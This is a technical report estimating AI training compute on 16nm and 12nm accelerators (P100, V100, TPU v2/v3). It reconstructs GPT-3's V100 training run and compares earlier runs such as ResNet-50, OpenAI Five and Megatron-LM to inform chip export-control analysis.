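# Large AI Training Runs on 16nm and 12nm Chips, and What They Show About Mature-Node Training Compute

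## The chips and the units of measurement

Between 2016 and about 2021, AI developers trained many of the best-known models of the time, including OpenAI's language model GPT-3, on chips from 16-nanometre and 12-nanometre production lines. They repeatedly used four chips. NVIDIA sold the P100 and V100, which are graphics processing units (GPUs) for data centres, and Google built the TPU v2 and TPU v3 (Tensor Processing Units) for its own data centres. All four are accelerators, chips whose design favours the arithmetic of neural networks.

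Factories now make much denser chips, and since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The training runs of 2016 to 2021 help show what someone could still train on chips from an older production line if an international agreement went further and limited advanced AI chips everywhere. Well-funded teams did these runs on the best chips they could get, which came from what is now an older line. The developers published many of the figures for how many chips they used, for how many days, and at what speed, whereas a data sheet gives only a chip's peak performance. The historical figures need to be corrected upwards for a decade of progress in chip design and training methods, and perhaps downwards for a builder who could not simply order the parts that NVIDIA and Google ordered.

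### What a node name means

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing, named with a length in nanometres (nm). Smaller numbers mean denser and more efficient chips, but the number is a label and shouldn't be used to calculate dimensions or density. If node names were true lengths, the number of transistors per square millimetre would rise with the square of the shrinkage, about threefold from 28nm to 16nm and by almost another 80% from 16nm to 12nm.

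The figures that NVIDIA (2017) published for its own chips are very different. The 28nm M40 has 8 billion transistors on 601 mm², or 13.3 million per mm². The 16nm P100 has 25.1 million per mm², a little less than double, and the 12nm V100 has 25.9 million, only 3% more. These are averages over whole chips, so they depend partly on the mix of logic and on-chip memory, but for estimation the P100 and the V100 belong to one manufacturing generation. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Volta Unveiled* lists the V100's process as "12nm FFN" from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and NVIDIA says TSMC customised the process for it. A real change of generation raises density much more, as in NVIDIA's 7nm A100 of 2020, which has about 65 million transistors per mm².

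### Mature or advanced?

People disagree about whether a 16nm chip is "mature", and US policy has two thresholds. *Thin Ice*, a study of older-generation Chinese chips by the research firm Rhodium Group, compares them. The Commerce Department's 2022 export controls classed logic chips at 16/14nm and below as leading edge. Its 2023 conditions for CHIPS Act subsidies defined legacy chips as those on 28nm or larger nodes. A 20nm chip fits neither definition. All four chips in the historical record count as leading edge.

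There is still a good reason to group 16nm, 14nm and 12nm chips with older technology. The best processors now come from nodes below 5nm, which require extreme ultraviolet lithography, a way of printing circuits with very short-wavelength light. Older deep ultraviolet machines are enough for 16nm. Rhodium Group notes that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC has also used them to make 7nm phone processors for Huawei. Because the same machines can make both advanced and mature chips, the group calls the divide between advanced and mature tools "blurry". From here on, "mature node" means 16nm, 14nm and 12nm, though a US export official would not use the term that way.

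A threshold in nanometres also does not account for how chips work together. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) points out that advanced packaging, which joins several chips into one unit, may let firms get around controls by combining mature-node chips. In 2023, US regulators expanded their tests for certain chips to include total processing performance and performance density.

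### What the four chips could do

The table below compares the four chips on the same measures. The GPU figures come from NVIDIA's specifications, including *Inside Pascal* (2016). Most of the TPU figures come from *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026). Peak throughput is a chip's highest specified speed, in trillions of floating-point operations per second (TFLOP/s).

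| | P100 | V100 | TPU v2 | TPU v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2016 | 2017 | 2017 | 2018 |
| Process node | 16nm | 12nm | 16nm | 16nm |
| Die area | 610 mm² | 815 mm² | under about 660 mm² | under 700 mm² |
| Peak 16-bit throughput | 21.2 TFLOP/s | 125 TFLOP/s | 46 TFLOP/s | 123 TFLOP/s |
| High-bandwidth memory | 16 GB | 16 or 32 GB | 16 GB | 32 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 732 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 700 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
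| Chip-to-chip links, total in each direction | 80 GB/s | 150 GB/s | 248 GB/s | 280 GB/s |
| 16-bit format | FP16 | FP16, sums in FP32 | BF16, sums in FP32 | BF16, sums in FP32 |

Several of these entries are for chips that come in more than one version. NVIDIA announced the P100 with 21.2 TFLOP/s of 16-bit arithmetic, but its data sheet for the card that fits an ordinary PCIe server slot lists 18.7 (NVIDIA, 2016). Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, use 19. That figure is presumably for the PCIe card, although the 300 watts they list beside it is the figure for the faster version. The V100 comes in three versions, listed at 112, 125 and 130 TFLOP/s in a later NVIDIA data sheet. These differences are too small to seriously affect an estimate of training compute, but they can lead two careful analysts to report different utilization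 for the same run.

A chip's peak figure is the number of operations its arithmetic units can perform per clock cycle, multiplied by its clock rate. The V100 has 640 Tensor Cores, circuits that each multiply two 4×4 matrices and add the result to a third. Each core performs 64 multiply-and-add steps per cycle, and by convention each step counts as two operations. That gives 640 × 64 × 2 = 81,920 operations per cycle, or 125 TFLOP/s at 1.53 billion cycles per second. The TPU v3 has four 128×128 grids of multipliers, which together perform 131,072 operations per cycle, or 123 TFLOP/s at 940 million cycles per second.

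The V100's peak 16-bit throughput is 5.9 times the P100's, although the two chips have almost the same transistor density and the same 300-watt power limit. A larger die and a slightly faster clock raised the throughput of the ordinary cores by a factor of about 1.5. The other factor of four came from the Tensor Cores, a change in chip design. Per square millimetre of silicon, the V100 does more than four times as much 16-bit arithmetic as the P100. The P100 is therefore a poor guide to what a 16nm line can produce, and estimating throughput from the node alone ("a 16nm chip does about 20 TFLOP/s") could be wrong by a large factor.

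NVIDIA's own comparison shows a larger gain. *NVIDIA Volta Architecture* (Larkin, 2018) reports a twelvefold increase in training speed, from 10 to 120 TFLOP/s, but it compares 32-bit arithmetic on the P100 with 16-bit arithmetic on the V100. That is fair for someone who had been training in 32-bit, but not as a measure of the difference between the two chips.

Google's first TPU, TPU v1, does not belong in the table because it could run a trained model (inference) but could not train one. Jouppi, one of the designers, recalled in a 2025 talk that Google realised in late 2014, with TPU v1 already in manufacture, that training capability limited its production of models. *Google's Training Chips Revealed* (Norrie, Patil and colleagues, 2020) lists what training requires beyond inference: more computation, more memory to keep intermediate results, numbers with a wider range than 8-bit integers,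 more programmability, and many chips working on one job. TPU v2 therefore replaced the older chip's conventional DDR3 memory with high-bandwidth memory and added links between chips. TPU v1's headline speed, 92 trillion operations per second, is twice TPU v2's, but those were 8-bit integer operations, which do not count towards training compute. A source that mentions "early TPUs" without a version number is not evidence of training capacity.

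### Memory and links

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. The P100 has four stacks of four chips each. Thousands of tiny vertical wires run through each memory chip, and a slab of silicon underneath, called the interposer, connects the stacks to the processor. This gives the P100 about two and a half times the memory bandwidth of the M40, which used conventional graphics memory.

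Training needs high memory bandwidth because a chip's arithmetic units sit idle without data. Dividing peak throughput by memory bandwidth gives the number of operations a chip must perform on each byte it fetches to keep those units busy. This ratio is 29 for the P100, 66 for the TPU v2, and almost 140 for the V100 and TPU v3. Large matrix multiplications can reach these ratios because they use each number many times. Many other training steps cannot, and most of the peak throughput goes unused while they run.

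HBM also matters because the processor's manufacturer does not normally make it. The V100's HBM, for example, came from Samsung. A country or company with a working 16nm line would still need a source of HBM, and the United States has controlled exports of it to China since 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service, some experts see HBM as a key chokepoint in China's production of advanced chips. All four chips had HBM, so the historical record provides no evidence about training at this scale without it.

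The companies count link speeds differently. NVIDIA advertises 160 GB/s for the P100 and 300 GB/s for the V100, which are totals for both directions. Jouppi and colleagues count only one direction, as network engineers do, and the table uses their convention. NVIDIA's links joined the GPUs inside a server, eight in the DGX-1, and traffic between servers went over a separate network. Google's links joined up to 256 TPU v2 chips, or 1,024 TPU v3 chips, directly to one another.

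### FP16 and BF16

Computers store a floating-point number as a sign, an exponent that sets the scale, and a fraction that sets the precision. The standard 32-bit format, FP32, has 8 exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. A 16-bit format halves the memory and data traffic per number and allows much faster arithmetic, but leaves fewer bits for the exponent and fraction. FP16 has 5 exponent bits and 10 fraction bits. BF16, which Google introduced with TPU v2, keeps all 8 exponent bits but has only 7 fraction bits.

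FP16 cannot hold a number above 65,504, and it starts to lose precision below about 0.00006. Training makes many tiny corrections to the model's parameters, and some of them round to zero in FP16. Programmers get around this with loss scaling, which multiplies the quantities by a large constant before the calculation and divides it out afterwards. BF16 covers practically the same range as FP32, up to about 3 × 10³⁸, so it doesn't need loss scaling and training is more stable. BF16 is less precise, with about two significant decimal digits to FP16's three, but neural networks tolerate that well if the chip adds up the products in FP32, as the V100 and both TPUs do.

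A BF16 multiplier also takes up about half the chip area of an FP16 one (8²/11²), because a multiplier's area grows roughly with the square of the fraction's length, counting one implied leading bit. Google had BF16 working on a 16nm chip in 2017. The V100's lack of BF16 was a design decision, and a new chip on a mature node could include it.

### Counting compute

Two units with nearly the same name cause a lot of confusion. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, and the size of a training run is a total number of FLOP. FLOP/s is a speed, operations per second. The relation between them is that of distance to speed, and authors are careless with the notation (many write "FLOPS" for either). For a training run:

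total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds of training

Utilization is the fraction of peak throughput that a chip achieves on average during training. Multiplying peak throughput by utilization gives sustained throughput, which is the number that matters. Utilization can be low. *Benchmarking the Performance and Energy Efficiency of AI Accelerators for AI Training* (2019) measured a V100 on a PCIe card at only 9% of its Tensor Core peak, or about 10 TFLOP/s. The paper's suggested causes are leftover 32-bit calculations, difficulty keeping the Tensor Cores full, and limited memory bandwidth. The card still trained more than twice as fast as it did in 32-bit arithmetic.

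Patterson and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison because they ran the same model, a 210-million-parameter language model called Transformer (Big), on three of the four chips. The P100 sustained 6.7 TFLOP/s, the TPU v2 28.8 and the TPU v3 61, or 32%, 63% and 50% of their peaks in the table. The TPU v3 has 2.7 times the peak of the TPU v2 but ran the model only 2.1 times as fast. Norrie and colleagues found that it was about 1.8 times as fast on average across Google's production applications. Its memory bandwidth was less than a third higher. Adding arithmetic units on the same node increases speed less than proportionally unless memory bandwidth increases with them.

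Reports on large training runs often give total compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in 24 hours at a sustained 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 86,400 seconds = 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Eight V100s would do that much in a day at peak speed. At 25 TFLOP/s per chip, close to what the V100 sustained for GPT-3, it would take forty V100s.

Transformer (Big), for example, took 1.61 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, or 0.19 petaflop/s-days. Eight P100s at 6.7 TFLOP/s each deliver 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, so the formula gives a training time of 300,000 seconds, or 3.5 days, which matches the time that Patterson and colleagues report. Using the P100's peak of 21.2 TFLOP/s would have given 1.1 days.

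Each TPU has two cores and each board carries four TPUs, so a count of "chips" or "devices" may be off by a factor of up to eight, depending on whether the writer counted cores, TPUs or boards. An estimate that starts from calendar days must also account for both utilization and time lost to failures. Jouppi and colleagues use the term goodput for the rate of useful progress after failures and recovery, so a system that loses 10% of its time has a goodput of 0.9 times its normal throughput. Google achieved 97% of normal throughput when it trained Gemini 1.0 on the later TPU v4, but an inexperienced operator with unreliable chips is unlikely to match that.

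## Reconstructing the GPT-3 run on V100 GPUs

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, is a language model with 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It had ten times as many as any earlier language model that used all its parameters at once. OpenAI trained it on V100s, so it is probably the best-known model trained on 12nm chips. OpenAI published enough to show how much compute the run took, but not how many chips it used or how long it lasted.

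An analyst can count a run's compute from the model, using its size and the amount of training text, or from the hardware, using the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. For GPT-3 the two counts agree almost perfectly because Patterson and colleagues derived the hardware count from the model count.

### Counting from the model

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. For each token, training has a forward pass, which calculates the prediction, and a backward pass, which calculates how to change the parameters to reduce the error. In the forward pass the chips multiply each parameter by some number and add the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. The backward pass contains two calculations of about that size. One works out how the error depends on the parameters, and the other how it depends on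 the activations, the intermediate results that each layer of the model hands to the next. That adds four operations, for a total of six:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derived this rule a few months before GPT-3 appeared. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, used a more exact parameter count of 174.6 billion and got 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, or 3,640 petaflop/s-days.

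The rule leaves out part of attention, the operation that relates each token to the ones before it, because that part multiplies activations by each other rather than by parameters. According to Kaplan and colleagues, it adds 2 × layers × context length × layer width operations to the forward pass for each token. GPT-3 has 96 layers of width 12,288 and a context length of 2,048 tokens, so this adds 4.8 billion operations to the other 349 billion, or 1.4%. The true figure is lower because half of GPT-3's layers use a form of attention that needs less compute and covers mainly nearby tokens. The omission matters more for longer contexts. At 32,768 tokens, full attention in a model of GPT-3's shape would add about 22%.

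Kaplan and colleagues also exclude the embedding parameters, a table that turns each token into a list of numbers. Including them makes almost no difference for GPT-3, where they are about 0.6 billion of the 174.6 billion parameters. But they are almost a third of the parameters in the smallest model OpenAI trained alongside GPT-3, which has 125 million. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), which uses the same two-to-one ratio of backward-pass to forward-pass compute, warns that ignoring embeddings can bias estimates for small models.

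For a large model with a short context, the model count is accurate to within a few percent if the developer has published the number of parameters and tokens.

### Counting from the hardware

The usual hardware figures for GPT-3 are 10,000 V100s running for 14.8 days at 24.6 TFLOP/s each. Multiplying them gives

10,000 × 24.6 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 14.8 × 86,400 seconds = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

which matches the model count to within rounding. The V100's peak is 125 TFLOP/s, so a speed of 24.6 means a utilization of just under 20%.

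Patterson and colleagues explain in an appendix how they arrived at these numbers. They took the total of 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP from OpenAI's paper. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told them privately in February 2021 that a V100 ran GPT-3 at 24.6 TFLOP/s. They based the figure of 10,000 chips on an NVIDIA press release, and 14.8 days is the time that many chips would need at that speed. They add that two weeks on 10,000 GPUs and 20 weeks on 1,000 are equivalent for calculating carbon emissions. The 10,000 is therefore an assumption, and nobody outside OpenAI and Microsoft seems to have published the actual number of chips.

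| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 174.6 billion | OpenAI's paper |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | OpenAI's paper |
| Type of chip | V100 | OpenAI's paper |
| Total compute | 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP | OpenAI's calculation from parameters and tokens |
| Sustained throughput per chip | 24.6 TFLOP/s | OpenAI's measurement, given privately to Patterson and colleagues |
| Power per chip, with its share of the server | 330 watts | OpenAI's measurement, given privately |
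| Chip-time | about 148,000 V100-days | Total compute divided by throughput |
| Number of chips | 10,000 | Assumption |
| Duration | 14.8 days | Consequence of the assumption |

The run took 148,000 V100-days of chip-time, or about 405 V100-years. This is the figure to carry forward because it does not depend on the assumed number of chips. The energy use does not depend on that assumption either. At 330 watts per chip, plus the 10% overhead that OpenAI reported for cooling and power delivery in the data centre, the run used 1,287 megawatt-hours.

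The agreement between the two counts is circular, so it is not evidence that the counting methods are accurate. Google's T5 model is a fairer test. Brown and colleagues calculated 3.3 × 10²² FLOP from the model, while Patterson and colleagues got 4.05 × 10²², or 23% more, from the number of chips, days of training and measured speed. An analyst with good data for either method should probably expect errors of about that size.

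### The Microsoft cluster

Brown and colleagues' only description of their hardware is that they trained all their models on V100s "on part of a high-bandwidth cluster provided by Microsoft". In the same month, Microsoft announced that it had built a supercomputer in its Azure cloud exclusively for OpenAI. The machine had 10,000 GPUs, more than 285,000 CPU cores, and a network connection of 400 gigabits per second for each GPU server. Microsoft said it would rank among the top five on the TOP500, the standard list of the world's fastest supercomputers. That list ranks machines by 64-bit arithmetic, so the claimed rank is a poor measure of how fast the machine could train a model.

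Microsoft did not name the type of GPU or mention GPT-3. The link between the two comes from NVIDIA's *OpenAI Presents GPT-3, a 175 Billion Parameters Language Model*, which is apparently the press release Patterson and colleagues had in mind. NVIDIA quotes OpenAI's sentence about "part of" a cluster and later describes the new supercomputer with its 10,000 GPUs. It does not say that GPT-3 ran on all of them, or even that the two clusters were the same.

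The two clusters were very likely the same, or one grew out of the other, since Microsoft designed its machine specifically to train OpenAI's models. If so, "part of" implies that the job used fewer than 10,000 chips and took longer than 14.8 days. At the same speed per chip, 5,000 V100s would have needed a month and 1,000 almost five months.

If all 10,000 GPUs were V100s, the cluster's peak was 1.25 EFLOP/s, and at GPT-3's utilization it would have sustained about 0.25 EFLOP/s. The network was much slower than the links inside each server. Each server's connection of 400 gigabits per second could carry 50 gigabytes per second (GB/s). Microsoft did not say how many GPUs shared it, but if eight did, as in NVIDIA's DGX-1, each GPU had 6.25 GB/s of network bandwidth, compared with 150 GB/s in each direction over its links to the other GPUs in the server. This 24-fold difference largely determines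 how engineers split a model across such a cluster.

### Splitting the model across chips

GPT-3 could not fit on one V100, which has 16 or 32 GB of memory. The model's parameters alone take up 350 GB in a 16-bit format and 700 GB in a 32-bit one. Training also produces a gradient (the direction and size of the suggested change) for each parameter, and Adam, the optimization method that OpenAI used, keeps two running averages for each. Together, the parameters, gradients and averages fill 1,400 GB in 16 bits, or 44 of the larger V100s. In 32 bits they fill 88. Activations need additional memory. The credits in OpenAI's paper mention memory optimizations for "fully half-precision training", so the real figure for the parameters, gradients and averages may have been closer to 44.

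Engineers combine three methods to spread the work across GPUs. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) describes them in detail.

Tensor parallelism splits individual matrix multiplications across chips. Each chip holds some columns of one matrix and the matching rows of the next, and multiplies its input by both in turn to get a partial result. The chips then add up their partial results, twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. This requires a lot of communication between chips, so engineers usually keep tensor parallelism inside one server.

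Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different servers. The first server might hold layers 1 to 8 and pass its activations to a second server with layers 9 to 16. This needs much less communication, but it leaves servers idle for part of each batch. The later servers sit idle until the first results reach them, and they finish before the early ones because the backward pass runs from the last layer to the first. To reduce the idle time, engineers split each batch of training text into microbatches and send them through one after another. With p stages and m microbatches, the idle time is (p − 1)/m of the time spent on useful work.

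Data parallelism then makes several copies of this whole arrangement. Each copy processes different text, and the copies combine their gradients before each parameter update.

OpenAI used the first two methods for GPT-3. Brown and colleagues write that they divided the model along both its depth and its width to minimize data transfer between servers, but they do not give the number of pieces. They must also have used data parallelism if the job ran on thousands of chips.

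The formula for idle time suggests that the number of chips matters more than the carbon calculation implies. OpenAI updated GPT-3's parameters after every 3.2 million tokens, or about 1,560 sequences of 2,048 tokens. Narayanan and colleagues used 96 chips per copy for a model of this size on the newer A100. If OpenAI did the same, with 12 stages of eight chips, 1,000 chips would hold about ten copies with some 150 sequences each, and idle time would add only 7%. With 10,000 chips, there would be 104 copies with 15 sequences each, and idle time would add 73%. These figures assume one sequence per microbatch and the simplest schedule; better schedules reduce idle time but require more communication. Ten times as many chips therefore need not finish a fixed job ten times sooner, though the example does not establish how many V100s OpenAI used.

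The parallelism method also affects how much speed per chip falls as a cluster grows. Narayanan and colleagues measured a GPT-3-sized model with a fixed batch on 384 A100s and then on 1,536. With tensor, pipeline and data parallelism together, speed per chip fell only from 153 to 141 TFLOP/s. With ZeRO-3, which spreads the parameters over all the chips and fetches them when needed, it fell from 144 to 44. Both methods ran on the same chips and network, so applying one cluster's utilization to a much larger cluster also assumes that the builder's software can maintain it at that scale.

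### Six operations or eight

The backward pass needs the activations from the forward pass, but storing all of them takes too much memory. Developers often keep only a few and run the forward pass again to recompute the rest. This adds two operations per parameter per token, raising the total from six to eight.

Both numbers are correct, since six counts only the arithmetic the model requires and eight counts all the arithmetic the chips perform. *Model Parallelism on Distributed Infrastructure* (2024) gives the corresponding terms, model FLOPs utilization and hardware FLOPs utilization. Narayanan and colleagues include recomputation in their speeds. They estimate that 1,024 A100s, each running at 140 TFLOP/s (45% of peak), could train GPT-3 in 34 days. If recomputation is excluded from the count, each chip does 105 TFLOP/s of useful work, or 34% of peak.

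Patterson and colleagues do not state which definition OpenAI's figure of 24.6 TFLOP/s is based on. They divide a total that excludes recomputation by this figure, so they treat all of it as useful. If OpenAI had counted recomputed operations, the useful speed would be about 18 TFLOP/s, or 15% of peak, and the run would have taken about 197,000 V100-days instead of 148,000. That uncertainty is much larger than any in the model count.

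Even 20% utilization leaves most of the V100s' peak compute unused. OpenAI has not published an account of why, but the usual causes are idle pipeline stages, communication between chips and limited memory bandwidth. Utilization can be this low on newer chips too. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for the main training phase on NVIDIA's B300, which has 18 times the V100's peak, and 18% when the slow periods after restarts are included, with recomputation excluded from both figures. Assuming 20% for V100-class chips therefore does not treat old hardware as especially inefficient, and the A100 results suggest that good engineering can achieve more.

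### Other estimates of the same run

Two other estimates of GPT-3's training time circulate widely, and both are shorter than the 405 V100-years implied by OpenAI's measurement.

In *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, a post for the GPU cloud company Lambda, Li calculated that training GPT-3 on one V100 would take 355 years and cost $4.6 million. Patterson and colleagues had not yet published the measured speed, so Li assumed 28 TFLOP/s. In a footnote, Li explains that this is double the V100's 32-bit peak of 14 TFLOP/s, which makes it the theoretical 16-bit speed of the V100's ordinary cores, without the Tensor Cores. Li knew about the Tensor Cores, but argued that in practice they speed up training by less than their peak suggests. The assumption was sensible and only 14% above the 24.6 TFLOP/s that OpenAI measured, but people who cite 28 TFLOP/s as the V100's measured speed on GPT-3 are mistaken.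 At the measured speed and Li's price of $1.50 an hour, the cost would be $5.3 million.

NVIDIA's *Scaling Language Model Training to a Trillion Parameters Using Megatron* gives a GPT-3 training time of seven months on 512 V100s, or 36 years on eight. Narayanan and colleagues, several of whom worked at NVIDIA, give 288 years on one V100, which is equivalent to 36 years on eight. Neither source gives the per-chip speed it assumed, but an analyst can calculate it by dividing the total compute by the chip-time.

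| Estimate | Chip-time | Speed per V100, counting 6 operations | Basis of the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterson and colleagues | 405 V100-years | 24.6 TFLOP/s | OpenAI's measurement |
| Li | 355 V100-years | 28 TFLOP/s | Twice the 32-bit peak |
| NVIDIA, from 512 chips | about 299 V100-years | about 33 TFLOP/s | Not stated |
| Narayanan and colleagues | 288 V100-years | about 35 TFLOP/s | Not stated |

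The two NVIDIA rows differ only because 288 V100-years on 512 chips comes to 6.75 months, which NVIDIA apparently rounded up to seven. NVIDIA's formula for training time uses 8 operations per parameter per token, not 6. If NVIDIA used that formula here, it assumed each V100 would perform about 46 TFLOP/s including recomputation, or 37% of peak.

NVIDIA's estimate reflects what its engineers thought a modest cluster could do, presumably with their own software, rather than what OpenAI did. It may well be realistic for 512 chips, since a small cluster loses less time to idle stages and communication. For a large run by a less experienced builder, OpenAI's 24.6 TFLOP/s is the safer figure because it comes from a run that produced a finished model. NVIDIA's 33 to 35 TFLOP/s is a reasonable optimistic case. The highest figure is about 1.4 times the lowest, which is a small difference compared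 with the errors that come from choosing the wrong inputs.

### Common errors

The worst of these for a dense model like GPT-3 is to use peak speed, which can distort an estimate in either direction. Dividing the total compute by 125 TFLOP/s gives 80 V100-years, a fifth of the likely figure. Multiplying 10,000 chips by 14.8 days at peak speed gives 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times too much. For a suspected training programme, the first mistake makes a given model look much easier to train than it is, and the second exaggerates what a known cluster can deliver.

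Another common error is to put all the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model into the formula. Such a model uses only some of its parameters on each token, and only those should be counted. Google's Switch Transformer has 1.5 trillion parameters, almost nine times as many as GPT-3, yet by Patterson and colleagues' count it took only about a quarter as much compute to train. Developers often advertise the total, so an analyst may have to search for the number of active parameters or infer it from the model's design.

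Analysts also tend to count only the final run. OpenAI trained seven smaller versions of GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens each, to see how performance changed with size. OpenAI's figures put their combined compute at 4.4 × 10²² FLOP, which adds 14% to the compute of the main model. This excludes failed runs, software tests, and experiments not reported in the paper. Patterson and colleagues note that developers rarely report how much compute such work uses. Their only example is a Google project on automated model design, in which exploration used about as much compute as the final training.

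OpenAI probably trained the full model only once. Brown and colleagues found that a bug had left some test questions in the training data, but decided that retraining would cost too much. A new builder might not get a run of this size right the first time, so a budget for the whole programme should allow perhaps twice the compute of the final run.

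## Other runs on P100 and V100 GPUs

Developers trained increasingly large models on P100s and V100s for about three years before GPT-3. These earlier runs help show whether 24.6 TFLOP/s is typical for a V100, and how unusual a run of GPT-3's size was for the hardware of its time. Few developers published all three of compute, duration and speed, but an analyst can usually calculate the missing figures from the others.

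### ImageNet in an hour

*Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD* (Goyal, Dollár and colleagues, 2017) describes training ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters, in one hour on 256 P100s at Facebook. The run made 90 passes through ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million labelled images. Eight P100s needed 29 hours for the same job, so the larger cluster kept about 90% of the smaller one's speed per chip.

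A model this small fits on one chip, so the team needed only data parallelism. Each P100 processed 32 images at a time, which raised the batch from 256 images on eight chips to 8,192 on 256. This cut the number of updates by a factor of 32, so the team made each update 32 times as large to compensate. Updates of that size disrupted the start of training, so the team increased the size gradually over the first five passes through the data. The final error rate was 23.74%, compared with 23.60% on eight chips.

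The error rate began to rise when batches exceeded 8,192 images. *Extremely Large Minibatch SGD* (2017) reports a run on 1,024 P100s that used a batch of 32,768 and took only 15 minutes, but its accuracy was 74.9%, against 76.3% for the Facebook run. Batch size therefore limits how many chips can usefully share a job, even when the network is fast enough. Goyal and colleagues estimated that each of their servers needed about 15 gigabits per second at peak, well below the 50 that their ordinary Ethernet cards provided.

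ResNet-50's forward pass takes about 4 billion multiply-and-add steps per image, or 8 billion operations, and the backward pass takes about twice as many, for a total of about 24 billion operations. At that rate, the run took 2.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and each P100 sustained about 3 TFLOP/s. Training GPT-3 took about 110,000 times as much compute.

### What the P100 lacked

Goyal and colleagues count four bytes for each parameter, which means they used 32-bit arithmetic. Three TFLOP/s is 28% of the P100's 32-bit peak, a respectable utilization. It is 14% of the 16-bit peak, which is twice as high.

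The P100 did all its arithmetic on ordinary cores, and switching to 16 bits could at best double its speed. The V100's Tensor Cores offered a much larger speedup because they are matrix units, which multiply whole 4×4 matrices. An ordinary core multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, so the chip has to fetch the numbers and issue an instruction for very little arithmetic. A Tensor Core uses each number four times, so the chip needs less area and power per operation to move data and handle instructions. Neural networks benefit greatly because most of their arithmetic is matrix multiplication.

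The P100 has no matrix units, so its speeds are relevant to a modern builder only if the builder's chips also lack them. The P100 runs are still useful evidence of how large clusters were and how long developers kept a job running.

### OpenAI Five

The largest of these earlier runs, which trained OpenAI Five, was probably on P100s too. OpenAI Five learned the team video game Dota 2 by playing against itself, and beat the world champions in April 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that it had by then used 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days of compute, or 6.7 × 10²² FLOP. The total was 820 petaflop/s-days when OpenAI switched it off nine days later. OpenAI had earlier given a round figure of 800. The model had only 159 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as GPT-3, but OpenAI trained it for 180 days spread over ten months.

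The evidence for the type of GPU used in the ten-month run is indirect. OpenAI reported that the system was running on 256 P100s in Google's cloud on 6 June 2018. The run began later that month, also in Google's cloud, and used between 480 and 1,536 GPUs to update the model.

The speed per chip also suggests P100s. After the match, OpenAI trained a second agent, Rerun, on 512 of these GPUs. Training used 150 petaflop/s-days between 18 May and 12 July 2019, which comes to 5.3 TFLOP/s per GPU if it never stopped. That speed is half the P100's 32-bit peak and close to the 6.7 TFLOP/s that Patterson and colleagues measured on a P100 with a language model, but it would be only 4% of a V100's peak. At Rerun's speed, the original run would have needed about 800 GPUs on average, well within the published range. Most of the GPUs were very likely P100s, though OpenAI could have mixed in others.

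The 770 GPUs are only those that updated the model. A similar number, between 500 and 1,440, ran the model to choose moves in the practice games, and up to 172,800 processor cores ran the games. Berner and colleagues estimate that updating the model accounted for only about 30% of the cost. Inferring the size of OpenAI's cluster from the compute figure would therefore miss at least half of its GPUs. The same error is possible with any system that learns from its own attempts, because producing those attempts also takes compute.

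Rerun shows how much compute a developer can save by starting with a finished design. During the original run, OpenAI changed the model, the training settings and the version of the game more than twenty times, carrying over the partly trained model each time. Rerun used the final design from the start, took a fifth of the compute, and won over 98% of its games against the original. Berner and colleagues point out that they could not have trained Rerun first, since its design depended on lessons from the longer run. A developer who copies a published method can use many such lessons without repeating the work that produced them.

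In small experiments on the early part of training, using eight times as many GPUs to process a batch eight times as large made learning only about 2.5 times as fast. Berner and colleagues suspected that large batches would help more later in training but did not test this.

### Megatron-LM

In *Megatron-LM*, Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019) trained a language model with 8.3 billion parameters on 512 V100s at NVIDIA. They report sustaining up to 15.1 PFLOP/s across the cluster, or 29.5 TFLOP/s per GPU. NVIDIA's engineers were presumably among the best in the world at getting speed out of a V100, so this figure might be a good upper estimate of what a less expert team could reach.

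The paper's other figures imply a lower speed. The model trained for 300,000 updates, each on 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or 157 billion tokens in total. That training required 7.8 × 10²¹ FLOP by the six-operation rule. Since 68,507 updates took 2.1 days, the whole run would have taken 9.2 days. Each GPU would then have done 19 TFLOP/s of useful work, about 15% of its peak.

Recomputation, which Shoeybi and colleagues used for every layer, probably explains most of the difference. Counting eight operations per parameter per token instead of six gives 25.7 TFLOP/s. The rest may be because the 15.1 PFLOP/s comes from a speed test, which used a slightly different version of the model and had none of the interruptions of a long run.

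OpenAI's figure of 24.6 TFLOP/s for GPT-3 could plausibly include or exclude recomputation. If it includes recomputation, GPT-3's useful speed was about 18 TFLOP/s, almost the same as Megatron-LM's. If not, OpenAI got about 30% more useful work out of each V100 than NVIDIA did, with a model 21 times as large.

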